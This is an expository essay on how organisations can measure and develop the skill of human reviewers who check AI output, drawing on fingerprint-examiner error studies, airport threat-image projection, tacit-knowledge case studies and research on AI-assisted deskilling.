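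Examiners could also answer "inconclusive", and including those answers in the total lowers the error rate. Six errors in 4,083 comparisons is about 1 in 680. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers and got 1 in 604, and said that after allowing for chance the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. For a study by another crime laboratory, the equivalent upper limit was 1 in 18. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, also objected to including inconclusive answers in a test of handwriting experts, whose false-match rate rose from 3.1% to 3.6% without those answers. A test of AI reviewers should report "not sure" answers separately, because otherwise reviewers could lower their error rates by declining to judge difficult cases.

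### Planted errors

Ulery's examiners knew they were being tested and may have taken extra care. Ideally they would not have known, but it is hard to slip test cases into casework that involves physical evidence. This is much easier with text and code, where an organisation can plant known errors in a reviewer's ordinary workload and record how many the reviewer catches.

Airports have long tested security officers with software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the officer reports something suspicious, the software immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 officers and about 1.2 million planted images.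 The software had added a threat to 2.9% of bags.

How many planted errors a test needs depends on what the organisation wants to show. Suppose a reviewer catches 29 out of 29. If the reviewer's true detection rate were 90%, the probability of this would be

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

and it would be smaller still at any lower rate. A perfect score therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 90%. Twenty-eight would not quite be enough, since 0.9^28 is about 0.052. The number rises steeply with the standard:

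| Detection rate to be shown | Planted errors needed if the reviewer misses none | Planted errors needed if the reviewer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A reviewer who really catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 in the test, so failing does not mean that a reviewer catches fewer than 90%. But someone who rejects everything will pass, so the workload must also include outputs known to be sound. Accepting 29 out of 29 of these would support a false-alarm rate of no more than 10%. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false-alarm rates because the airport's records gave only the total number of rejected bags, many of which officers had rejected for good reasons such as oversized liquids.

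Ranking reviewers takes more data than showing that one of them meets a standard. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 planted images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. The recommended minimum is 0.8 when scores have consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that took 159 to 324 images, depending on the half-year. The number rose over time because officers caught more of the planted images, and a test that nearly everyone passes cannot distinguish the best officers from the good ones.

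### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The calculation for 29 errors assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Suppose 10 of the 29 were so crude that anyone would notice them. Only the other 19 would then test the judge, and a perfect score would support a detection rate of only about 85%.

Airport software that plants images of threats in X-ray scans often makes crude errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images and found that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% when the software added the threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it added the threat to a bag. Officers may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

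The airport also sent people through security with prohibited items, which let Buser and colleagues compare the planted images with something closer to a real threat. Officers caught 79% of these items, a lower rate than for planted images. But officers who did better on planted images also tended to catch more of the real items, and a score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% better odds of catching an item. So the planted images were useful for comparing officers, even though they overstated how well officers detected threats.

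The best errors to plant in AI outputs are probably ones the AI system itself has made. An organisation can keep errors that tests or users later exposed and put them back into similar outputs. Invented errors are likely to resemble human mistakes, which reviewers already know how to spot. Even genuine AI errors are a biased sample, because they exclude any kind of error that everyone has so far missed.

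The design of a test can also give reviewers unintended help. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) criticised firearms studies in which the right gun was always among the choices. Examiners could pick the closest match instead of deciding whether any gun matched, and these studies underestimated false matches more than 100-fold. Similarly, reviewers who know that every batch of ten outputs contains one planted error could look for the worst of the ten, whereas in real work they have to decide whether anything is wrong.

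Planted errors also need the reviewers' consent and a way to remove every error before it does harm. In 2021 Linux maintainers learned that University of Minnesota researchers had sent them deliberately flawed patches to see whether they would catch the flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman then banned contributions from the university. The airport officers knew that the software was monitoring them, but not which bags it would use to test them.

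A reviewer's test results may not hold for a new AI model. PCAST points out that a test shows how well a method works only on the kinds of problems it included, so a method that works on clear DNA samples may fail on complex mixtures. Similarly, a reviewer who catches 95% of one model's faults may catch far fewer of its successor's if those are subtler. The organisation also knows least about a model's typical faults when the model is new, which is when it most needs realistic ones to plant.

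Testing also takes time. If 2.9% of outputs contain a planted error, a reviewer will see 29 of them in 1,000 outputs. At 20 outputs per working day, this takes ten weeks, so a team that changes models every three months would have about three weeks left to use the result. Planting more errors would speed up the test, but people are more likely to notice things that occur often, so the reviewer's score might overstate how well they catch rare faults.

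### Repeated cases, second readings and stated confidence

An organisation can also test a reviewer on cases whose correct answers it does not know, by giving the reviewer each case twice. Suppose the reviewer can only accept or reject, and gives different verdicts on 10% of the cases. One verdict in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 5% of all the verdicts are wrong. A consistent reviewer can still be wrong, because they may make the same mistake both times.

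In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners, each on 25 pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive" rather than the opposite answer. Reviewers of AI work would also need enough time between tests to forget the case, though a striking mistake in a report may be easier to remember than the ridges of a fingerprint.

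In a blind second reading, another person judges the same case without knowing the earlier verdict. No two examiners in the 2011 study made the same false match, so a second reading would have exposed all six false matches. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude 0.85% of matching pairs, which is more than the roughly 0.56% expected if their errors were independent, but far below the 7.5% rate for a single examiner. The second reader must also be unable to guess the earlier verdict from being sent the case, as they could if an organisation sent only rejected outputs for a second reading.

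Having a second reviewer read the same outputs can give a rough detection rate without planted errors, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 10 in common, and investigation confirms them all. The first reviewer caught 10 of the second's 15, which suggests that the first reviewer detects about two-thirds of faults. The total would then be about 30, including 5 that both reviewers missed. If some faults are hard for everyone to see, the true total is higher and the reviewers' detection rates are lower than these estimates.

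Reviewers can also state how likely they think each output is to be faulty. This takes more account of a vague unease than a simple yes or no, and it allows others to check whether the reviewer's confidence means anything. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A reviewer's score is the squared difference between the probability they give that an output is faulty and the outcome, which is 1 if the output is faulty and 0 if it is sound. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who gives an 80% chance of a fault scores 0.04 if the output is faulty and 0.64 if it is sound. Reviewers get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs they rate as 80% likely to be faulty will turn out to be faulty.

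Good calibration does not show that a reviewer can find faults. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who gives every output a 2% chance of being faulty is perfectly calibrated and gets an excellent score of about 0.02, but has not helped anyone find a fault. An organisation should therefore check whether a reviewer's score beats that baseline. The fingerprint examiners' sense of difficulty was informative, because their exclusions were more often right when they found the comparison easy. But they also rated the comparison "very easy" or "obvious" in 13 of their 450 wrong exclusions.

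### When nobody knows the right answer

Restaurant inspectors have no answer key and must decide how a long health code applies to each kitchen. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports an experiment with the health department for Seattle and the surrounding county. The department randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to spend one day a week for four months visiting restaurants in pairs. The two inspectors scored the same visit separately before comparing notes, and they disagreed in 60% of inspections.

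That figure may overstate the disagreement, because it counts inspections rather than individual judgements. If inspectors agreed on each of 20 items 95% of the time, they would still differ on at least one item in about 64% of inspections. Much of the disagreement was also about how to record a problem. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that inspectors cited major items differently even when they agreed on the risks to food. Two reviewers of an AI-written report could likewise notice the same weakness and file it under different rubric headings.

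The department used the disagreements to write guidance and train the inspectors working in pairs. Ho then compared more than 28,000 solo inspections by inspectors from both groups. Those in the peer-review group recorded 17–19% more violations, and their results varied less from one inspector to another. The increase came mainly from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations. The published results don't show whether the 60% figure fell. Greater consistency also doesn't prove greater accuracy, since a group can learn to agree on a mistake. When Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, tried peer review with patent examiners, the benefits were much weaker and the costs much higher than they had expected from earlier research.

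Discussion can also lead a perceptive minority to give way to the majority. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a voting rule that can select the minority's answer without anyone having to give reasons. Each person answers a question and predicts how other people will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

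Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in that state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outvoted. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted on average, so the rule correctly picks it.

Suppose 100 reviewers read an AI-written report, and 65 call it sound and 35 call it faulty. If they predicted on average that only 20% would call it faulty, the rule picks "faulty", because 35% is more than they predicted. The idea is that people who notice something unusual often know that others will miss it. Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. In some questions, dermatologists judged from pictures whether skin lesions were malignant. In others, people estimated how much works of art were worth.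 Art professionals tended to guess low, so the majority recognised a $100,000 work as expensive only about 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

Prelec had earlier developed a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards people for honest answers when nobody can check them. It scores predictions for accuracy and gives each answer a score based on

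log(actual share of votes / predicted share of votes)

In the example, using natural logarithms, the answer "faulty" scores about 0.56 and "sound" about −0.21. Under the theory's assumptions, a reviewer does best by answering honestly, even when the majority disagrees. The serum can discourage reviewers from hiding their unease, but it doesn't make them better at noticing faults.

The surprisingly popular rule fails when everyone's evidence is misleading, and it helps little when people have no idea how others will answer. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general-knowledge questions, where most predictions were close to an even split. It can also fail with tacit knowledge, because an expert who sees a fault at a glance may think it obvious to others. Suppose that 30 of 100 reviewers sense a real fault and expect 80% of their colleagues to see it, while the other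 70 expect 15% to call the report faulty. The average prediction is 34.5%, which is more than the actual 30%, so the rule picks "sound". The rule can also favour a false belief if the people who hold it know they are in the minority. And it needs a panel, so it can't validate a single expert whose skill nobody else shares.

### When the law requires reasons

A good record may justify trust in a judge who gives no reasons, but people affected by a decision often have a right to know why it was made. US courts admit expert testimony based on experience, but not just because the expert vouches for it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court considered an analyst who had concluded that a burst tyre was defective, largely by looking at it and feeling it. The Court held that trial judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, including the kind based on experience,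 and upheld the decision to exclude his.

The Court accepted different kinds of proof from different experts. For a perfume tester who can tell 140 scents apart at a sniff, it suggested asking whether others in the field would accept the tester's training. It also said that judges might ask how often an engineer's experience-based method had given wrong results, which a black-box study measures. But under the official notes to the federal rule on expert testimony, witnesses who rely mainly on experience must explain how it led to their conclusion. An error rate may therefore help an expert get into court but not be enough on its own. PCAST draws a contrast with medicine, where doctors may act on hunches because they have the patient's consent and act for the patient's benefit.

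Public officials may also have to explain their decisions. US courts can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency did not explain it adequately, and they generally judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. Suppose an AI system recommends granting a permit and an official refuses because the application feels wrong. The applicant has no stated reason to dispute, and a court cannot tell whether the feeling came from skill or prejudice. The official can still investigate because of the feeling, then refuse the permit if the investigation finds a reason. A company usually has no duty to explain why it rejected AI-written code.

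Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. With some exceptions, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biological features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

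Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum rate for detecting errors and does not require overseers to explain an override, although other laws may require reasons for the final decision. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer's record of catching planted errors would be better evidence of competence than a job title.

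### A final veto or a closer look

An organisation can let a reviewer's unexplained suspicion block an output permanently or trigger a closer check. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a d-prime of 1 checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of them bad. If every flag were a final veto, the organisation would lose 98 good outputs to stop 8 bad ones. If every flag instead led to a closer check that caught 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejected 5% of the good ones, the organisation would stop about 7 bad outputs and lose about 5 good ones, but would need to do 106 closer checks.

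A trigger also puts less pressure on the reviewer. When the Seattle health department began publishing restaurant ratings based on inspections, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but independent inspectors who did not report to the restaurants found no appreciable change in the risks. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings made inspectors more lenient. Reviewers may likewise keep quiet about slight unease if they know that a flag will end a colleague's project, whereas a nurse who calls a rapid response team out of worry is only asking someone to look at the patient.

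A veto makes more sense when waiting does little harm and a mistake would be irreversible, or when no closer check exists. Even then, it can be temporary. An engineer acting on instinct alone could stop an AI system from deleting a database, and the team could work out afterwards whether the deletion was safe.

When a reviewer's flag only triggers a closer check, that check may miss the fault the reviewer sensed. If the checker then releases the output because the reviewer could give no reason, the organisation loses the judgement that its written checks lacked. It should record every flag that a closer check dismissed and compare it with what happened later. Most reviewers may deserve no more than the power to trigger a check, just as only about 10% of the bail judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. Reviewers whose dismissed flags repeatedly prove right would have a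 good claim to a veto.

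## Field studies of how unspoken expertise is passed on

Testing can identify reviewers whose unexplained judgement is good, but an organisation also needs a way to develop more of them. Most trades have relied on newcomers working beside experts. In their 1991 book *Situated Learning*, Jean Lave, an anthropologist, and Etienne Wenger, a learning theorist, called this "legitimate peripheral participation". The newcomer starts with real but minor tasks and takes on more important ones over time.

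One of their examples was tailoring in Liberia, where apprentices learned the steps of making a garment in reverse order. They began with buttons and hems, then learned to sew the pieces together, and finally to cut the cloth. By then an apprentice had handled many finished garments and knew how the pieces had to fit. A crooked button is also cheaper to fix than a bad cut. This arrangement gives apprentices the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, provided the expert's corrections are right.

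### What laboratories could not learn from papers

If people could learn all this by reading, they would not need to work beside anyone. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The laser was small, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The laser was a good test case because success was easy to recognise.

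Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had the skill, or had taken on someone who worked there. Collins told Physics Today that someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from the capacitor to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. A visitor to a laboratory with a working laser would have seen the capacitor held close to the electrode in a metal frame, and could have copied this without knowing why it mattered.

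Some of the papers were incomplete on purpose. One of the Canadian scientists told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove that you had done something but never enough for others to do it. So the study shows only that these papers were insufficient, not that no document could have been sufficient. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors.

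Visits often failed too, because even the scientists with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One of them had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, described a harder case. Physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for a very long time once set ringing. They measured this as a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Western laboratories wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but in about 20 years none had measured a Q above roughly 50 million.

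In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group measured a Q above 100 million in June 1999, after another week with Checkhov. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and time how fast the vibration dies away. Friction in the suspension makes the crystal look worse than it is. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. Checkhov used fine silk, which he greased with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Too little grease made the thread stick and slip, while too much let the crystal wobble, and the experimenters judged the right amount by eye. The Glasgow group also learned patience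 from Checkhov, who would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result they would once have accepted after a morning of similar readings.

Most of this can be written in a paragraph once somebody knows that it matters. The Russians had even mentioned in a book that a fatty film was important. The visits gave the Glasgow group a sense of which details deserved attention, and how much. Collins did not think any of the knowledge they acquired was the kind that might be impossible to state. He suggested that scientists could help others by reporting how many attempts a measurement had taken. He also mentioned that an Australian group had reported repeating the Russian result independently, so a visit was probably not the only way to learn the method.

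The Glasgow group gained trust as well as skill from the visits. After a few days in Moscow, they believed the Russian figures, although they had never seen a high Q measured. They still believed them after weeks of poor results with a crystal that Checkhov had left behind. He then said the crystal was not as good as he had told them. They turned out to be right to trust him, but they would probably have persisted just as long if the figures had been wrong. A newcomer who learns to review AI work from a respected colleague may absorb that colleague's mistaken confidence in the same way.

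### Whether expertise can disappear

A skill that people pass on only by working together may die out when the work stops. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this about nuclear weapons in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They drew on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories.

Much of a weapon designer's job resembled overseeing AI, because it meant judging a computer's output. Programs of up to a million lines predicted how a design would behave, but they left out important physics. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured explosive power, and they needed a feel for which parts of the output to believe. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues who had seen designs tested. Designers estimated that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps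 ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't.

One interviewee thought the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. If recruitment to such a small group stops, the number of designers falls only years later. Suppose that each of 50 designers works for 30 years after ten years of training, so that on average five retire every three years and five trainees replace them. If recruitment stops for ten years, the number of designers stays at 50 during that time because people already in training replace those who retire. Over the next ten years nobody finishes training, and the number falls to about 33 even if recruitment has resumed.

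MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how other countries had built the bomb. Their newspaper summary of their case, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, reports that the Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American design from a spy in 1945 and took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. But Soviet engineers also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the time taken is a poor measure of what the description left out.

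In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis adds the example of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. Its designers had access to all the documents of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. This comparison has a similar weakness, since the Livermore designers were trying new designs and materials, which might have failed for experienced designers too.

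MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a country starting again would know roughly how hard the task was, could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power, and might find a simpler route to a crude bomb. Records published by the National Security Archive (2025) support part of this. They describe a 1960s experiment in which a handful of young physicists at Livermore produced a credible weapon design in three years from unclassified information alone. However, *Weekly document 8* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, argues that the hardest part is having any confidence that an untested design will work. This matters for AI oversight because an overseer needs to tell whether a design is sound, and people may be able to produce a plausible design from documents long before they can do that.

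Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that this lack will probably not stop it. He also points out that some skills become unnecessary. Copying DNA once required a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

The best-known case of apparent loss concerns Fogbank, a classified material in American warheads. Congressional auditors at the GAO linked delays and higher costs in the warhead programme to a poorly managed risk. They said that the government's nuclear security agency had lost the knowledge of how to make the material because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency denied losing the knowledge and said that the new material was at least as good as the old.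 The missing records make it hard to say how much of the trouble came from lost skill. Los Alamos later reported that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have warned their successors about it.

### When experts no longer need help

Newcomers get minor tasks largely because experts need somebody to do them, but this was no longer true in some American supermarkets described in Lave and Wenger's book. These supermarkets kept apprentice butchers at the wrapping machine, out of sight of the experienced staff who cut the meat. The arrangement was efficient for the shops, but the apprentices learned little about cutting.

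Matt Beane, who studies technology at work, found something similar in operating theatres. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs extra hands, so a trainee is part of the operation from the start. Beane explained in Robohub's *Beyond safety is robotic surgery sustainable* that a surgical robot lets one surgeon do most of the procedure alone. He spent two years comparing the two kinds of surgery at five hospitals. According to his IEEE Spectrum article *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he watched 94 operations totalling 478 hours, then interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 more teaching hospitals.

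Beane's paper *Shadow Learning* (2018) reports that trainees learned open surgery well by gradually doing more of it, but had very little to do in robotic surgery. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that they got ten to twenty times less practice. A minority became competent anyway, by means that their hospitals neither approved nor punished. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of broader training, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and found opportunities to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane calls this shadow learning. It preserved the skill among a few people, but it did not help trainees who followed the official programme, and it reduced the expert correction that makes practice safe and useful.

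Beane watched both kinds of surgery, so he could trace how the trainees lost practice, which a survey of their test scores would have missed. But the study can't show how many trainees now fall short, or by how much. It covered leading hospitals, one make of robot and mainly urology, and Beane relied on senior surgeons to say which trainees were doing well. A tenfold drop in practice also doesn't imply an equal drop in skill, particularly if trainees make up some of the difference after they qualify.

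Callen Anthony spent two years observing four groups in an investment bank for *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*. Anthony wanted to know how people come to trust analytical software without understanding how it works. The bankers used such software to produce financial analyses and had two ways of deciding whether an analysis was valid. Since all four groups belonged to the same bank, the difference was probably related to how each group organised its work.

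Beane, in an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports Anthony's finding that the bank increasingly separated junior analysts from the senior partners who interpreted the results. A junior who passes on the software's figures and never hears which ones the partner distrusted doesn't learn the software's faults or how the partner spots them. The partners can still catch errors because they learned the work before this separation, so the bank may not notice the problem until they retire. Anthony's evidence makes this easy to believe, but a study of one bank can't show how often it happens elsewhere, and it did not measure how many bad analyses each group let through.

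### When juniors know the technology better

New technology can also reverse the direction of teaching. Beane and Anthony (2024), in *Inverted Apprenticeship*, note that an occupation's senior members usually have both the most practical skill and the highest position. When a new technology requires skills they lack, they may keep their position and use their juniors to acquire those skills.

Having juniors teach seniors could work well for checking AI output, since a junior may know how a model behaves while a senior knows what a bad report looks like. But familiarity with a tool is a poor guide to how well someone understands its risks. In 2023 Katherine Kellogg and colleagues interviewed 78 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group who had recently used GPT-4 in an experiment, and asked how they would deal with senior colleagues' worries about the technology. Many of their suggestions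 went against what AI specialists advised at the time. For example, the juniors tended to propose changes in how people worked when the specialists would have changed the system itself. The researchers recorded what the juniors would recommend but did not observe them teaching their seniors.

Generative AI may also unintentionally reduce contact between juniors and seniors. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some said they now took most of their questions to Claude instead of colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that junior people came by less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. That may be true for questions juniors know to ask, but the Glasgow group in the sapphire case did not know to ask about grease and patience. The survey and interviews also record the impressions of employees at the company that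 makes Claude. Researchers would need to follow the same juniors for years, as Beane followed surgical training, to see whether they miss anything important.

### The costs of apprenticeship

Apprenticeship had serious faults long before AI, so losing some of it is not entirely bad. It is slow, and a trade that needs ten years to train a designer can't adapt quickly when the work changes, as reviewers' work does with each new AI model. It also takes up experts' time. For example, the most advanced British laser laboratory became harder to approach as it received more enquiries.

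Access to unspoken expertise is also unequal. Dennis describes how physicists in the 1930s struggled to build cyclotrons, an early kind of particle accelerator, without someone from the Berkeley laboratory where Ernest Lawrence had invented them. Lawrence's group had published many papers, but these were not enough. American graduate schools of the time discriminated against Jews, African Americans and women. When a skill spreads only through personal contact, people excluded from that contact can't make up for it by reading, whereas anyone can study a written rubric, though it may omit a great deal.

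Personal contact can also spread mistakes. One group of laser builders passed on the equations for the shape of their electrodes, along with the impression that the metal had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Scientists elsewhere in Britain built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that the needless precision wasted perhaps six months and £2,000, which the British laboratories could have saved by talking to one another.

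In medicine, such differences can last for years. In 2009 David Asch and colleagues grouped obstetricians in Florida and New York by where they had trained. Among women treated by graduates of the worst fifth of training programmes, 13.6% had major complications, compared with 10.3% for the best fifth. The programmes may have admitted different kinds of doctor, though scores on licensing exams did not explain the gap. If the training was responsible, some of these doctors learned worse habits from their teachers and kept them.

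An apprentice who learns only from an expert's corrections cannot discover where the expert is wrong. An organisation could help by having newcomers and experts judge the same AI outputs separately, compare their verdicts, and later find out which outputs were faulty. The newcomer would still see what the expert notices, and both could learn from the cases the expert got wrong.

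## Evidence on whether AI-assisted work still produces experts

Newcomers can compare their judgments with an expert's only after doing enough of the work to form their own. The surgical trainees Beane observed lost that practice because robots left them little to do. Newcomers with AI assistants still get the task, but they can have the assistant do the hard part.

### Learning a skill with AI help

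Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. All of them used Python regularly, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. A randomly chosen half had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

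People who had used the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points instead of 17. Either way, the gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation and unlikely to be due to chance. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average.

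The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, the part of the quiz closest to oversight. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median was three errors without the assistant and one with it.

How people used the assistant made a large difference:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
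|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| No assistant available | 26 | 23 | 67% |

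The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, slightly more than those without the assistant. But they chose to work this way, and they may have been more motivated or more able learners. Researchers would have to assign the method at random to find out whether it helps.

The experiment also did not closely resemble learning on the job. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could, nobody needed Trio for their own work, and the quiz came straight afterwards. More than half the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. The result therefore concerns experienced people learning something new, and the loss might be larger or smaller for beginners. The experiment also didn't test help from a human colleague, who might have done just as much harm by handing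 over finished code. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents that write whole programs, because those leave people less to do.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had already found a similar effect among nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils practised maths in four 90-minute sessions, some with only their notes and textbooks, some with an assistant much like ChatGPT, and some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers. They then took an exam without help.

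Compared with pupils who had only books, those using the ordinary assistant scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Those using the tutoring version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. The guardrails therefore prevented most of the harm, but the practice gains did not carry over to the exam. The tutoring version also had the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, so some of its advantage over the ordinary assistant may have come from more accurate help rather than from withholding answers.

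*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a common pattern in controlled experiments, in which AI help can improve people's work at the time but leave their ability to work without it unchanged or worse, depending on how the help is designed. A manager who looks only at finished work could easily miss this, because someone who has learned nothing can hand in the same program as someone who has learned a lot.

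Tests that forbid AI can measure people's own skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that does not enforce limits on AI help. A style of practice that the study links to AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. Among users who started in the AI era and reached a leading university contest, those who moved further towards this style tended to do better without AI. This suggests that some people can use AI heavily and still become very good. It doesn't show that AI made them better, since people whose skills had suffered would probably not have qualified.

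### Losing a skill

Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person once had. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title to describe novices who never become skilled. An expert who has lost some skill may recover it with practice and can often remember what good work looked like, while a novice who never learned may not notice that anything is missing.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors worked at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres used the tool for only some patients, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the tool was introduced.

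In the three months before doctors started using the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the tool. The confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Something else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. The patients were different, and the researchers could adjust for only some of their characteristics. The centres also recorded many more examinations in the later period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been more rushed.

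The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before the tool arrived, even though randomised trials have generally found that such tools increase detection. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, working conditions had worsened, or the doctors' own searching had declined so much that the tool made up only part of the loss.

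Even if the tool was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have lost only the habit of searching hard, because they were used to the machine alerting them. The result is the same for the patient, but a habit is probably easier to restore than a skill. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out which they had lost.

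### When AI passes on the habits of the best workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a more encouraging result among 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Its developers had trained it on earlier conversations, including those of the most successful agents.

Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and those with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Less skilled agents also began to write more like the best agents.

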